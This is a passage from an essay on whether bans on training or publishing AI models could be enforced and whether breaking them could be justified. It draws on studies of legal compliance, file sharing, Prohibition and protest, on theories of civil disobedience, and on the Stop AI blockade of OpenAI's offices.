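| None | None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Threefold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| Sixfold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| Fiftyfold | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, but even the threefold rate would put such a model within reach of a small group in three years. This would matter little if the result were no better than models that people could already download. Larger models are more worrying. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the level at which SB 1047 would have applied, would take 4.6 × 10²³ after three years of sixfold yearly gains. That is below the treaty's upper limit, so a company could train it with the inspectors' approval. A group with 16 H100s could train it secretly in about 11 months.

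Small groups might not benefit as much as this suggests. Ho and colleagues warn that efficiency may improve faster for very large training runs than for small ones, but they did not have enough data to check. They also measured progress when there was no ban, among companies that spend billions on research.

### Whether a ban would slow the improvement

A ban would probably slow these gains, since companies would have less reason to pay for research into models they could not train. Researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, and if the ban covered publication, they could no longer build freely on one another's results.

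A shortage of chips would not by itself stop people from improving AI algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out what hardware their inventors had used. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer, and the MIRI draft would let people keep 16. Nine needed almost no computation. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, trained their models on a single machine with eight chips far weaker than H100s.

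These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model, so researchers used more computation than the figures show. They might have managed with less if they had needed to. The amounts were also rising, and if the trend continued, the inventors of a typical improvement in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. A strict limit on hardware might therefore slow progress more in the future than it would have in the past. But people with fewer chips would use them more carefully and might look for improvements that suit small machines. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest controls on hardware would not stop language models from improving.

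A lasting ban would have to restrict research as well as chips, and disobedience could do the most damage in research. A researcher who anonymously publishes a better training method helps everyone who is breaking the ban, while a hobbyist who keeps a forbidden model affects few other people. The researcher may also need only a few chips to find the method. Most such ideas turn out to be useless, and testing one properly often takes a large cluster, which gives the authorities some protection. But they would have to prevent nearly every important publication, much as the American government once had to prevent every leak of PGP.

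A ban might not work even if researchers obeyed it. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers will achieve far less once AI systems can do AI research. Anyone with a copy of such a system could look for better methods without recruiting colleagues, so running a model at home would no longer be a harmless form of disobedience.

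## Whether disobedience would weaken a ban's legitimacy

If developers openly disobeyed an AI ban, their colleagues would probably see the ban as less legitimate, but the general public might well side with the government. A government can enforce a law that few people respect, but it has to catch and punish many more people.

The argument that defiance would bring down a ban has four steps:

1. Developers consider the ban unjust.
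2. Some of them break it where others can see.
3. Other people conclude that the ban is unjust, or that nobody can enforce it.
4. Those people obey it less, and voters and politicians stop supporting it.

Depoorter and Van Hiel (2015), in *Copyright Alert Enforcement*, cite a theoretical model of a similar spiral, in which public disobedience undermines a law's legitimacy and so increases opposition to it. Earlier disputes over software support the first two steps, although few developers have openly broken a law. The other two steps depend largely on people who have never heard of model weights. Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain, but several studies are relevant to parts of it.

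### Obedience and legitimacy in Chicago

The best-known evidence that legitimacy affects obedience is in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the social psychologist Tom Tyler. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People's own moral standards and their belief that they ought to obey the authorities mattered most to whether they followed everyday laws, such as those on parking and littering. Self-interest mattered less.

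Tyler also asked what makes people see an authority as legitimate. Those who had dealt with the police or the courts cared a great deal about whether the procedure was fair, and they were more likely to think it was if they had been able to give their side. Consistent with this, Carl Richell of System76 took a conciliatory tone after a Colorado senator listened to him. But he also got the exemption he wanted, so the procedure may have had little to do with his tone.

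In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a largely admiring review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) noted that only 291 people in the second round of interviews had had serious contact with the police or courts, and that several causal theories might have fitted their answers equally well. Hamilton therefore thought these results needed careful replication. Hamilton also questioned how long fair procedures can keep people loyal, since citizens who are short of potatoes may not be satisfied with the freedom to complain about the shortage. Similarly, a developer who lost their job because of a ban might not be satisfied with having been consulted about it.

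Moral belief would do less to make people obey an AI ban than it does for most criminal laws. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, so people would go on obeying the law against it even if they despised the police. But Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* lists copying software, drinking and drug use among the illegal acts that some Americans do not consider wrong. Developers who had lawfully shared model weights before a ban would be unlikely to start thinking that sharing them was wrong as soon as it became illegal. Their obedience would depend more on whether they trusted the people who had judged the models dangerous.

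### Whether contempt for one law spreads to others

An unjust law might also make people less willing to obey other laws, which would give legislators a further reason to repeal it. The law professor Janice Nadler tested this idea in three experiments. *Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) describes the first, in which 98 undergraduates read newspaper stories, half of them about laws. Some students got versions that made the laws look fair, and others got versions that made them look unfair. For example, everyone read about laws that let the government seize property linked to crime, but one version stressed their usefulness to the police and the other their threat to civil liberties.

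The students then estimated, in what they believed was a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight offences, including speeding, illegal parking and drunk driving. Those who had read about unfair laws were more willing to break the law overall, by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Copying software illegally was the only individual offence for which the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

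It is easier to say you might break a law than to break it, so Nadler's other two experiments used mock jurors. Participants read or watched a news report about David Cash, a young man who walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl. The friend then murdered her. The report ended with Cash either going to prison for a year or going unpunished. Participants then judged an unrelated case in which a homeless man had clearly stolen a shopping trolley. Because he had two earlier convictions, a guilty verdict would mean life in prison. The judge's instructions required that verdict, so anyone who chose "not guilty" was refusing to apply the law.

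| What participants had read | Students who chose "not guilty" | Adults who chose "not guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Cash went unpunished | 43% | 39% |
| Nothing about Cash | 40% | 24% |
| Cash went to prison | 41% | 16% |

Overall, the 228 students who read about Cash reacted almost identically to both endings, but women and men reacted in opposite directions, which Nadler had not expected. The ending did make a difference among 149 adults she recruited online. But neither the 39% nor the 16% differed significantly from the 24% among people who had read nothing about Cash, so Nadler could not tell whether the unjust ending had made some people defiant or the just ending had made others more obedient.

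Mullen and Nadler's later paper, *Moral Spillovers*, measured real behaviour. Participants read about a trial whose outcome supported, offended or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. Those whose convictions it offended were more likely to keep a borrowed pen than those whose convictions it supported.

These experiments suggest that contempt for one law can spread to others, at least for an hour or so. They offer no evidence that it lasts for months or leads to anything more serious than taking a pen. Participants were reacting to an injustice, not to somebody else's disobedience, so developers who broke an AI ban would still have to persuade the public that the ban was unjust.

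Nadler's materials show how far such persuasion can go. In a trial run, 88 other students gave the favourable stories about the laws an average rating of 5.05 on a nine-point scale of justice and the unfavourable ones 2.95, though each story was only about 500 words long. A government could use such stories too, answering every developer's account of censorship with its own account of the pandemic that the ban was meant to prevent.

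People might also lose faith in a ban they considered fair if they came to think everyone was ignoring it. Nadler cites an argument by the legal scholar Dan Kahan that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheats can make other taxpayers think cheating is normal. News of mass arrests for keeping forbidden models could have the same effect on hobbyists who had assumed that few others had them.

### Severe penalties and file sharing

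The American record industry's campaign against people who shared music online is the closest parallel to a crackdown on individual developers. From 2003 the industry demanded money from people including teenagers and students, and more than 20,000 people reportedly settled. One person who fought in court ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs, and another owed $675,000 for 30.

In *Copyright Backlash*, Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011) surveyed 404 students aged 18 to 24 who had downloaded music illegally. Severe penalties had a modest deterrent effect, but they also increased hostility to copyright, especially among the heaviest downloaders. Yet students who faced severe penalties in the study planned to download more in future than those who faced moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with any deterrent effect, and the survey measured plans rather than actual downloads, so it is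 better evidence of resentment than of behaviour.

In 2011 the industry switched to milder methods and arranged for internet providers to send customers warnings. Students' views of illegal downloading did not become stricter. Depoorter and Van Hiel questioned 455 students between 2011 and 2015 and compared their answers with others from 2003. On a scale where 9 meant very immoral, illegal downloading averaged 4.86 in 2003 and 4.08 in 2014. Students who read about the warnings also judged the industry's policy almost as unjust as those who read about the earlier demands for money, perhaps because they disliked the thought of their internet provider watching them.

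The lawsuits probably don't explain most of this tolerance, since students were already lukewarm about copyright when the campaign began. But the results suggest that a government would struggle to win respect for a ban later by going easier on offenders. The survey also supports Tyler's view that conscience matters more than fear. Downloaders and non-downloaders gave nearly the same estimates of the risk of getting caught, but downloaders saw less wrong with downloading, though some may have been making excuses.

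Other research on file sharing found that threats work. France passed a law in 2009 under which repeat offenders could lose their internet access. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries. They found that growing awareness of the law raised French sales by 22% to 25%, and by more in the genres that people pirated most. Levin, Dato-On and Manolis (2007) also found severe threats effective against illegal downloading. FutureFive's *Do you care where your illegally downloaded files come from?* (2016) reported British research in which the risk of punishment cut unlawful sharing by nearly 40%.

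The French study deserves the most weight because it measured purchases instead of opinions, and people can resent a law and still obey it. However, French downloaders could buy the same songs legally for about a euro each, whereas a ban on a powerful open-weight model might leave developers with no lawful way to get anything like it. Developers would have as much reason as the downloaders to resent the law and a stronger reason to break it.

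Resentment also seems to depend on whether people see themselves as targets. *Norms and Enforcement* (Depoorter and Vanneste 2006) found that severe penalties did not backfire among people who did not share files. If developers are like file sharers, long sentences would reduce respect for an AI ban mainly among those who publish models.

### Alcohol prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, though not drinking itself, from January 1920 to December 1933. The evidence from Prohibition does not clearly show that a law cannot survive mass disobedience, though people often cite it as proof.

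Nobody could count illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. It barely changed just after repeal and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

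By these estimates, Americans still drank about a third less in the later years of Prohibition than before it, despite widespread bootlegging. Drinking did not jump when alcohol sales became legal again, so something besides the law must have been holding it down by then, such as poverty or changed habits. Miron, one of the two economists, later became more sceptical. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), he concluded that the ban had only a modest effect and might even have increased drinking, possibly because forbidding alcohol made some people want it more.

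*Did Prohibition Really Work?* defends the ban's record. Campaigners had spent a century turning Americans against alcohol, and many states had voted to go dry before the national ban began. The essay argues that Prohibition drastically changed drinking habits and that a hard core of voters still wanted it back after repeal. It attributes repeal mainly to the Great Depression, which made a legal drinks industry attractive as a source of jobs and tax revenue. The timing gives this some support, because drinking had partly recovered years before repeal. Disobedience made Prohibition less useful, as it did the encryption controls that the US government relaxed in 2000, but politicians kept both until they had another reason to relax or repeal them.

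Unlike Prohibition, a ban on publishing or training AI models would affect a specialist activity. Tens of millions of Americans drank during Prohibition, including police officers, jurors and members of Congress, and almost everyone knew somebody who broke the law. Few voters have ever downloaded model weights, so offenders would have much less power at elections and much less sympathy from people who had done the same thing.

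The comparison would be closer if the ban took away something that ordinary people used every day. Millions of office workers might quietly ignore a law against chatbots, for example. The MIRI draft would avoid this by leaving existing models in use. The Hawley bill is in between, since most people would not notice its ban on importing Chinese models, but some would be using apps that depended on them.

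Prohibition also led to violence that the public could see, because bootleggers fought over customers who paid well. People who share model weights usually give them away, so an AI ban would be unlikely to produce gang wars, and voters would have one less reason to turn against it. But drinkers knew from experience what alcohol did to them, while hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether a model could help build a weapon. Support for an AI ban would therefore depend on trust in experts, which a few bad predictions could damage.

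### When defiance discredits the defiers

Disobedience can also increase support for a ban if it makes the ban's opponents look dangerous. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested how people react to extreme protest, which they define as actions that seem harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking motorways and vandalising property. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, and registered their plans for three of them in advance.

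In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme methods. In five, they also supported its central cause less. The movements included animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns, and the effect depended little on participants' prior views on the issue. Participants judged the actions immoral, felt less connection with the protesters, and then identified less with the movement.

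Whether this would happen to developers depends on what they did and what the public believed about it. Printing PGP's source code or turning DeCSS into haiku did no obvious harm, and most people would probably have found both charming. But if a developer uploaded a model that the government had linked to biological weapons, even people who disliked the ban might want nothing to do with someone who seemed willing to risk a pandemic to make a point.

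Developers who wanted public sympathy would therefore do better to break the ban with a harmless model that it covered by accident, because a prosecution would then embarrass the government more than the defendant. Ageless Linux followed similar reasoning when it planned to give cheap computers to schoolchildren. But activists sometimes misjudge what will win public sympathy. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the protest research, found that self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support.

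James Ozden, who studies protest movements, objects in the notes *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments leave out publicity. The researchers showed every participant a protest, whether moderate or extreme, but in real life most people never hear about a moderate protest. An extreme one may therefore do a cause more good overall, even if each viewer likes it less.

His point is fair for a cause that suffers from neglect. Publicity would probably have helped the Linux developers whom California's age-signal law covered by mistake, because almost anyone who heard about their situation could see the problem. It would help less in a dispute over dangerous models, where it would also draw attention to the danger. The experiments are also limited because they recorded people's immediate reactions. Someone angry about a leaked model in March might have forgotten it by June or decided that the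 leak did no harm.

### Developers, voters and courts

Developers who oppose a ban would need little persuading that it was illegitimate. Defiance would influence undecided developers more, especially if a maintainer they respected took part. CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, describes a file-sharing experiment in which what people thought others found acceptable mattered more than their moral concerns. If a project's best-known contributors defended sharing a banned model, newcomers would probably come to think it acceptable too.

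The ban would lose legitimacy among developers faster if a popular developer received a long prison sentence, or if evidence emerged that officials had exaggerated the danger. Developers are unusually able to check such claims. If thousands of them had run a model at home and found that it gave useless advice about pathogens, they would trust the next warning less. But the ban could gain legitimacy among them if the government published tests that outsiders could repeat, exempted small models and gave developers a real chance to object. The many programmers who already dislike AI might respect the law from the start.

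The general public's opinions are much less fixed. In 2024 support for SB 1047 was 31 points higher in one poll than in another that described the bill less favourably. A ban could therefore be popular when it passed and still have shallow support. Its legitimacy among voters would suffer most if it took away services they used, or if the first defendants were easy to like. The people who fought the record industry in court were a single mother and a graduate student, and Depoorter and Van Hiel write that the media portrayed the industry's targets as unlucky scapegoats. Voters would also resent a ban that punished students while large companies or the armed forces went on using the same models.

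Judges tend to apply laws they dislike. In 2008 the federal judge in the single mother's case begged Congress to change the penalties, and wrote that it would be a "farce" to equate her with a financial firm that copied for profit. In 2012 an appeals court nevertheless restored the $222,000 award against her. Open defiance might even make judges stricter, since Judge Kaplan issued his order in the DeCSS case partly to avoid rewarding it.

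Juries are less predictable. Even among the adults in Nadler's experiment who had read nothing about Cash, 24% refused to convict a plainly guilty man, presumably because they thought a life sentence absurd. If 12 jurors each had that chance of refusing and none changed their mind, only about one jury in 27 would convict unanimously. Real juries would convict far more often, because jurors persuade one another and American courts rarely tell them the likely sentence. Still, prosecutors might struggle to convict a teenager of a crime that carried 20 years.

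Officials may lose faith in a law when enforcing it takes up their time and achieves little. New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923, a decade before the national ban ended, and left enforcement largely to federal agents. In 2000 a British commission that included police officers concluded that the law enforcement focus on cannabis "weakens respect for the law", as Nadler notes. These officials faced enormous numbers of ordinary offenders. A few dozen defiant developers would not wear down a police force in the same way, although the security agencies might give up on a training ban if foreign laboratories kept publishing better models.

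### After a disaster or a harmless decade

A disaster that people could trace to an open-weight model would probably strengthen a ban's legitimacy more than any campaign. Voters who had never thought about AI would have a reason to support the ban, and anyone who kept sharing such models would look reckless, as the protesters did in the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues. Many developers would also change their minds. Those who still objected might keep breaking the ban in secret, but they would have much less reason to do it openly.

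The disaster's effect on the ban's legitimacy would depend on what caused it. If a company's closed model had caused it, developers could ask why the law punished hobbyists for somebody else's mistake. If the ban was already in force and the culprit had used an illegally shared copy, the disaster would show that the danger was real and that the ban had failed to prevent it. Some people would demand harsher enforcement, and others would call the policy useless. After a frightening event, more people would probably want harsher enforcement, at least for a year or two.

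Ten years without a disaster would be harder to interpret. Supporters would say the ban had worked, while opponents would say the danger had never existed. Nobody could settle this under a worldwide ban, because there would be no country without one to compare. If some countries had stayed out and their citizens had used powerful models for a decade without serious harm, opponents would have a strong argument. Developers would notice first, since they would be working with people in those countries. Businesses would follow once they saw competitors using better tools.

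People who had secretly kept banned models would know that nothing terrible had come of it, but they could hardly say so without confessing to a crime. Word would therefore spread slowly, among friends. Their experience would also prove little if the ban was meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, because one would expect thousands of harmless copies before the first harmful one.

A training ban would become more burdensome over time. As governments lowered the limit on computation to keep up with better algorithms, the law might reach small laboratories and hobbyists just as the original fear faded. Prohibition began with strong public support and lasted less than 14 years. An AI ban that followed the same course would be most vulnerable to disobedience in its later years, when more people had a reason to break it and the public had begun to forget why it was passed.

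## When breaking an AI ban could be justified

Openly breaking an AI ban could be morally justified if the ban violated a basic liberty, lawful protest had failed, and breaking it put few other people at risk. Publishing a short forbidden program might meet these conditions, but releasing the weights of a dangerous model almost certainly would not, even if the developer were sincere.

### Rawls's conditions

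In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that people in a nearly just democracy should normally obey even laws they consider somewhat unjust, but he accepted civil disobedience on three conditions.

- The injustice must be serious and clear. Rawls mainly meant violations of basic liberties, such as free speech or the vote, and blatant denials of equal opportunity. He thought people should not normally use civil disobedience against unfair taxes, because it is too hard to establish that a tax is unjust.
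- The protesters must have appealed to the majority lawfully and in good faith, without success. They need not try every legal route, and in extreme cases, such as a law against a weak minority's religion, they need not try any first.
- They must show restraint. If every group with an equally good complaint broke the law at once, respect for law might collapse, so such groups should coordinate to limit the total.

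Rawls said the list was probably incomplete and mentioned injury to innocent third parties as a further consideration. He also expected protesters to accept punishment, partly because this helps convince the majority that they are sincere.

A ban on publishing code restricts speech, so it could be a clear injustice if the government had no good reason for it. A limit on training compute is more like a tax. Whether the limit is unjust depends on how dangerous large models are and what people lose without them, and experts disagree about both.

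### Whether anyone has a right to disobey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people in a liberal state have no right to civil disobedience. A right protects people even when they use it badly, so a right to civil disobedience would protect racists who broke the law as much as their opponents. In his view, a liberal state already gives everyone a fair share in politics, and people who break the law to get their way take more than their share. They may still be justified in a particular case, but only if their cause is right. In an illiberal state, people may exercise the political rights that the law denies them.

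By Raz's argument, a Chinese developer could have a right to publish forbidden criticism of an AI ban. An American who broke the law in protest would be justified only if their objection to the ban was correct. Neither would have a right to release a dangerous model, because even a liberal state could legitimately forbid that.

Kimberley Brownlee disagrees with Raz. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) she defends a moral right to civil disobedience, even in liberal states, based on respect for conscientious conviction. She tests a conviction by whether people live consistently with it, judge others by it too, accept the consequences of acting on it, and try to explain it to others. Someone who breaks a law openly usually does better on these tests than someone who quietly asks for an exemption. But a conviction can pass all of them and still be false. A developer who sincerely believes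 a model is safe may deserve leniency from a judge even if she is wrong about the model.

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that uncivil disobedience, including secret, evasive or even violent lawbreaking, can be justified. People who hid fugitive slaves, for example, would not have helped them by inviting arrest. A developer who secretly gave a banned privacy tool to a dissident could make a similar argument. Delmas still expects lawbreakers to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives, so her argument supports secret lawbreaking much more easily than lawbreaking that endangers people.

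Robin Celikates, a political philosopher, objects that Rawls reduces civil disobedience to a polite appeal by people who already accept the system. He sees it as principled, collective lawbreaking that reopens decisions, and he doesn't require participants to accept punishment. Theresa Züger, in *Re-thinking Civil Disobedience* (2013), also wants the concept to cover digital protest. In 2001 about 13,000 people protested against the airline Lufthansa's role in deportations by flooding its website with requests. The organisers had announced the protest in advance, so the action and its purpose were public even though most participants were anonymous. A German appeals court acquitted one of the organisers in 2006.

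On this broader view, someone who uploads forbidden weights under a false name and explains why could be practising civil disobedience. But nobody can ask an anonymous uploader what safety tests they ran, or hold them responsible if the model contributes to someone's death. This lack of accountability hardly matters when a protest only slows a website for a morning.

### Publishing a program and refusing to report

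Suppose a developer breaks the ban by posting, under her own name, five pages of code for training a small language model. If she had first campaigned against the rule, Rawls could probably accept her protest, because she would be exercising free speech, the code would add almost nothing to what textbooks already contain, and the police could easily identify her. Raz would also require the rule to be wrong, which seems likely for code this harmless.

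She could not take the code back after releasing it, so irreversibility alone cannot make a release wrong. A short program can still be harmful. If the same five pages described a way to train a dangerous model for a sixth of the usual cost, publishing them could do more damage than uploading an ordinary model.

An open refusal to report is easier to undo, because the person can hand over the information later. In the 1950s Alabama ordered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) to produce a list of its members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. In 1958 the Supreme Court sided with the NAACP, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost jobs. A maintainer who refused to give the government the names of her foreign contributors would have a similar argument, at least if those contributors had reason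 to fear being named.

A start-up that refused to report a large training run would have a weaker justification. Inspectors cannot check a run they do not know about, and the company would be hiding a possible danger rather than protecting vulnerable people. If it announced the run and refused only to describe the method, officials could at least investigate. Rawls would probably call this conscientious refusal, which means disobeying a direct legal order, though not necessarily as an appeal to the public.

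### Why releasing a powerful model is harder to justify

A developer cannot take back a model that should not have been released, whereas a government can lift a mistaken ban. Uploading a model is non-violent, but it could still do far more harm than a crowd smashing windows. Raz similarly pointed out that a strike by ambulance drivers may do more harm than many violent acts.

Irreversibility also gives the most optimistic person too much power. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem "the unilateralist's curse". Imagine that 100 developers each have a copy of a dangerous model, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

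1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Even if all 100 were careful and well-meaning, at least one would probably still release the model. Real developers read the same evidence and influence one another, so their mistakes would not be fully independent and the risk would be lower. But the example shows why a developer should doubt her own judgement if she finds that most informed colleagues would not release a model. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should often defer to the group, for instance by taking a vote.

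The people at risk would also have no say. A developer who releases a dangerous model decides alone what risk people in every country will face. Drivers also put strangers at risk, but under rules that voters can change, and most pedestrians benefit from roads too. Someone who goes to prison for a protest bears much of the burden herself, but imprisoning a developer would do nothing for the victims of a pandemic caused with her model.

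Finally, releasing model weights achieves what the law was meant to prevent, whatever the majority thinks of it. This isn't always a decisive objection, since the Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 were also doing what was forbidden. But their protest left the decision with others, because the police could remove them and the counter would still be segregated the next day. Released weights would remain available even if the release didn't persuade voters.

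Sci-Hub, a website that gives away millions of research papers in violation of copyright law, is a closer comparison. Its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, runs it under her own name and hasn't waited for legislators to change the law. Many researchers think she is right. But the main harm is lost income for publishers, who could in principle be compensated.

These objections are strongest when a model adds a serious new danger. If a ban also covered an old model no more capable than thousands already in circulation, releasing that model would be more like posting the five pages of code.

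### The defence of releasing it anyway

The best defence of breaking an AI ban starts with the weakness of the evidence for the ban. Rawls wrote that a government may limit liberty of conscience for the sake of public order only on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe don't meet that standard, because serious researchers disagree about them and even the MIRI team was unsure where the danger begins.

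A ban might also leave only governments and a few companies with the most powerful models, which they could use to watch or manipulate everyone else. Outsiders would have no comparable models to check whether this was happening. Access could also end overnight without a full explanation, as it did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to vote out, that would be as irreversible as publishing a model's weights.

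Many of the people bound by a ban might never have consented to it. A treaty led by the United States and China would put pressure on people in countries that had no part in writing it, and Chinese citizens could not vote out the officials who signed it. A developer who broke the ban could therefore say that she was returning to the public a power it had never agreed to give up.

If all this were true, and a government were using secret models to end free elections, Rawls's conditions would no longer apply, because the society would not be nearly just. Releasing a model might then be justified as resistance to tyranny. But it might not help much, because few individuals own the hardware to run the largest models well. Releasing one would help foreign governments and large companies more than ordinary citizens.

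In a working democracy, the strongest reply is that legislatures exist to settle disagreements about risk. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people need law because they must act together while disagreeing about what is right. Whether or not the model is released, the decision will rest on someone's disputed forecast. Legislators can question experts, make exceptions and later change their minds, whereas a developer who uploads the weights makes a permanent decision for everybody. Even if she is a better forecaster than the legislators, that doesn't give her authority over the people she puts at risk.

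Ronald Dworkin considered a similar dispute in the 1980s, when protesters tried to stop the deployment of American nuclear missiles in Europe. He distinguished laws that people think unjust from policies they think unwise or dangerous, and put most objections to the missiles in the second group. He thought disobedience over policy is much easier to justify when it tries to persuade the majority than when it tries to force the majority to give in, since a majority is normally entitled to choose a policy that others think foolish. Most arguments about AI risk are about policy in this sense, though a ban on publishing research would also raise a question of justice.

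The reply is weaker if legislators rely on secret evidence or refuse to reconsider. Daniel Markovits argues in *Democratic Disobedience* (2005) that protesters may break the law to make a democracy reopen a question it has neglected, but not to impose their own answer. A developer could do this without uploading a model. She could publish forbidden test results that contradicted the government's forecast, or announce that she had kept a copy of a banned model and would not delete it. Either act would risk prison and force a public argument without giving the model to a stranger, provided she stored it securely. She would also need to leave out any test results that showed people how to misuse a model.

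### The activists who chained OpenAI's doors

The same standard should apply to people who break the law because they want AI banned. Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco area, demands a permanent international ban on AI development. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, its members chained and padlocked the front doors of the company's headquarters and sat down in front of them. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that one of the group's founders used a bullhorn to call the protest civil disobedience.

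Police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, and somebody had to cut the chains off. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science for more than 40 years. In November 2025 she told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what they would do if they believed that.

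At her trial in 2026 she hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell did testify for her. The jury was not persuaded that her fear of AI entitled her to break the law and convicted her of four misdemeanours, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026).

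Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one of them, interference with a business, because of free-speech problems. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines and fees. Her jail term began on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) said she was probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

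Kaufmyn meets several of Rawls's conditions. She acted openly and said beforehand that she would accept the consequences. She broke trespass law rather than a law about AI, but Rawls allowed this because people often cannot break the policy they oppose. The blockade also did little harm to OpenAI. The District Attorney's statement accused the protesters of endangering public safety but did not mention any injuries. The accusation has some basis, because a chained door can trap someone in a fire.

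It is less clear whether Kaufmyn had tried lawful means. The police had offered to let her protest lawfully a few feet away. After her conviction, she said Stop AI was beginning to turn from AI companies to legislators, "the ones that need to stop those companies", which suggests that the group had made little effort to persuade anyone in government before it blocked the doors. But others had made the case to California's legislature, and the governor vetoed the resulting bill in 2024.

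The injustice was not clear in Rawls's sense either, because Stop AI relies on a disputed forecast just as much as a developer who thinks a ban is needless. Kaufmyn can object that AI companies are risking people's lives without their consent, and the same objection applies to releasing dangerous weights. Both objections are serious if the danger is real, and legislators should judge whether it is.

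The necessity defence fitted Kaufmyn's protest badly, because chaining a closed office on a Saturday could not plausibly have prevented human extinction. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers California held that people can never use this defence when they break a law to protest against some other policy, partly because they can always ask Congress to act. That ruling did not bind the state court that tried her, but it illustrates a difference between the legal defence and Rawls's theory. A defendant claiming necessity has to show that the act could stop the harm, while Rawls asks protesters to persuade other people to stop it, so the blockade's ineffectiveness made it easier to justify as civil disobedience than as necessity.

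In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Markus Holdo (2026) goes further and suggests that citizens have a responsibility to disrupt AI's normalisation. He cites the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption makes people confront injustices they would rather ignore. Blocking a door may do that. But a developer who thinks a ban will entrench a surveillance state could claim a similar responsibility to disrupt the ban, so an argument for disruption needs some limit on the methods people may use.

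The standard that excuses a harmless forbidden program also makes Kaufmyn's blockade a defensible protest, although a stronger effort at lawful persuasion should have come first. A modest punishment would be consistent with that judgement, since Rawls expected even justified protesters to accept one. Occupying a working office is somewhat harder to defend because it disrupts other people more. Wilkins (2026) reported in August, in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, that 13 students had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed by force. A hunger strike is easier to defend, since it endangers only the striker and is usually legal. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December.

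Sabotage would be the closest equivalent to releasing a powerful model. An activist who destroyed a data centre to prevent extinction would be acting on their own forecast, endangering strangers and taking the decision away from everyone else. The damage might be less permanent than a release of weights, because the company could rebuild the data centre, but any deaths would be irreversible. Someone who would excuse only one of these acts is probably judging the cause rather than the act itself.
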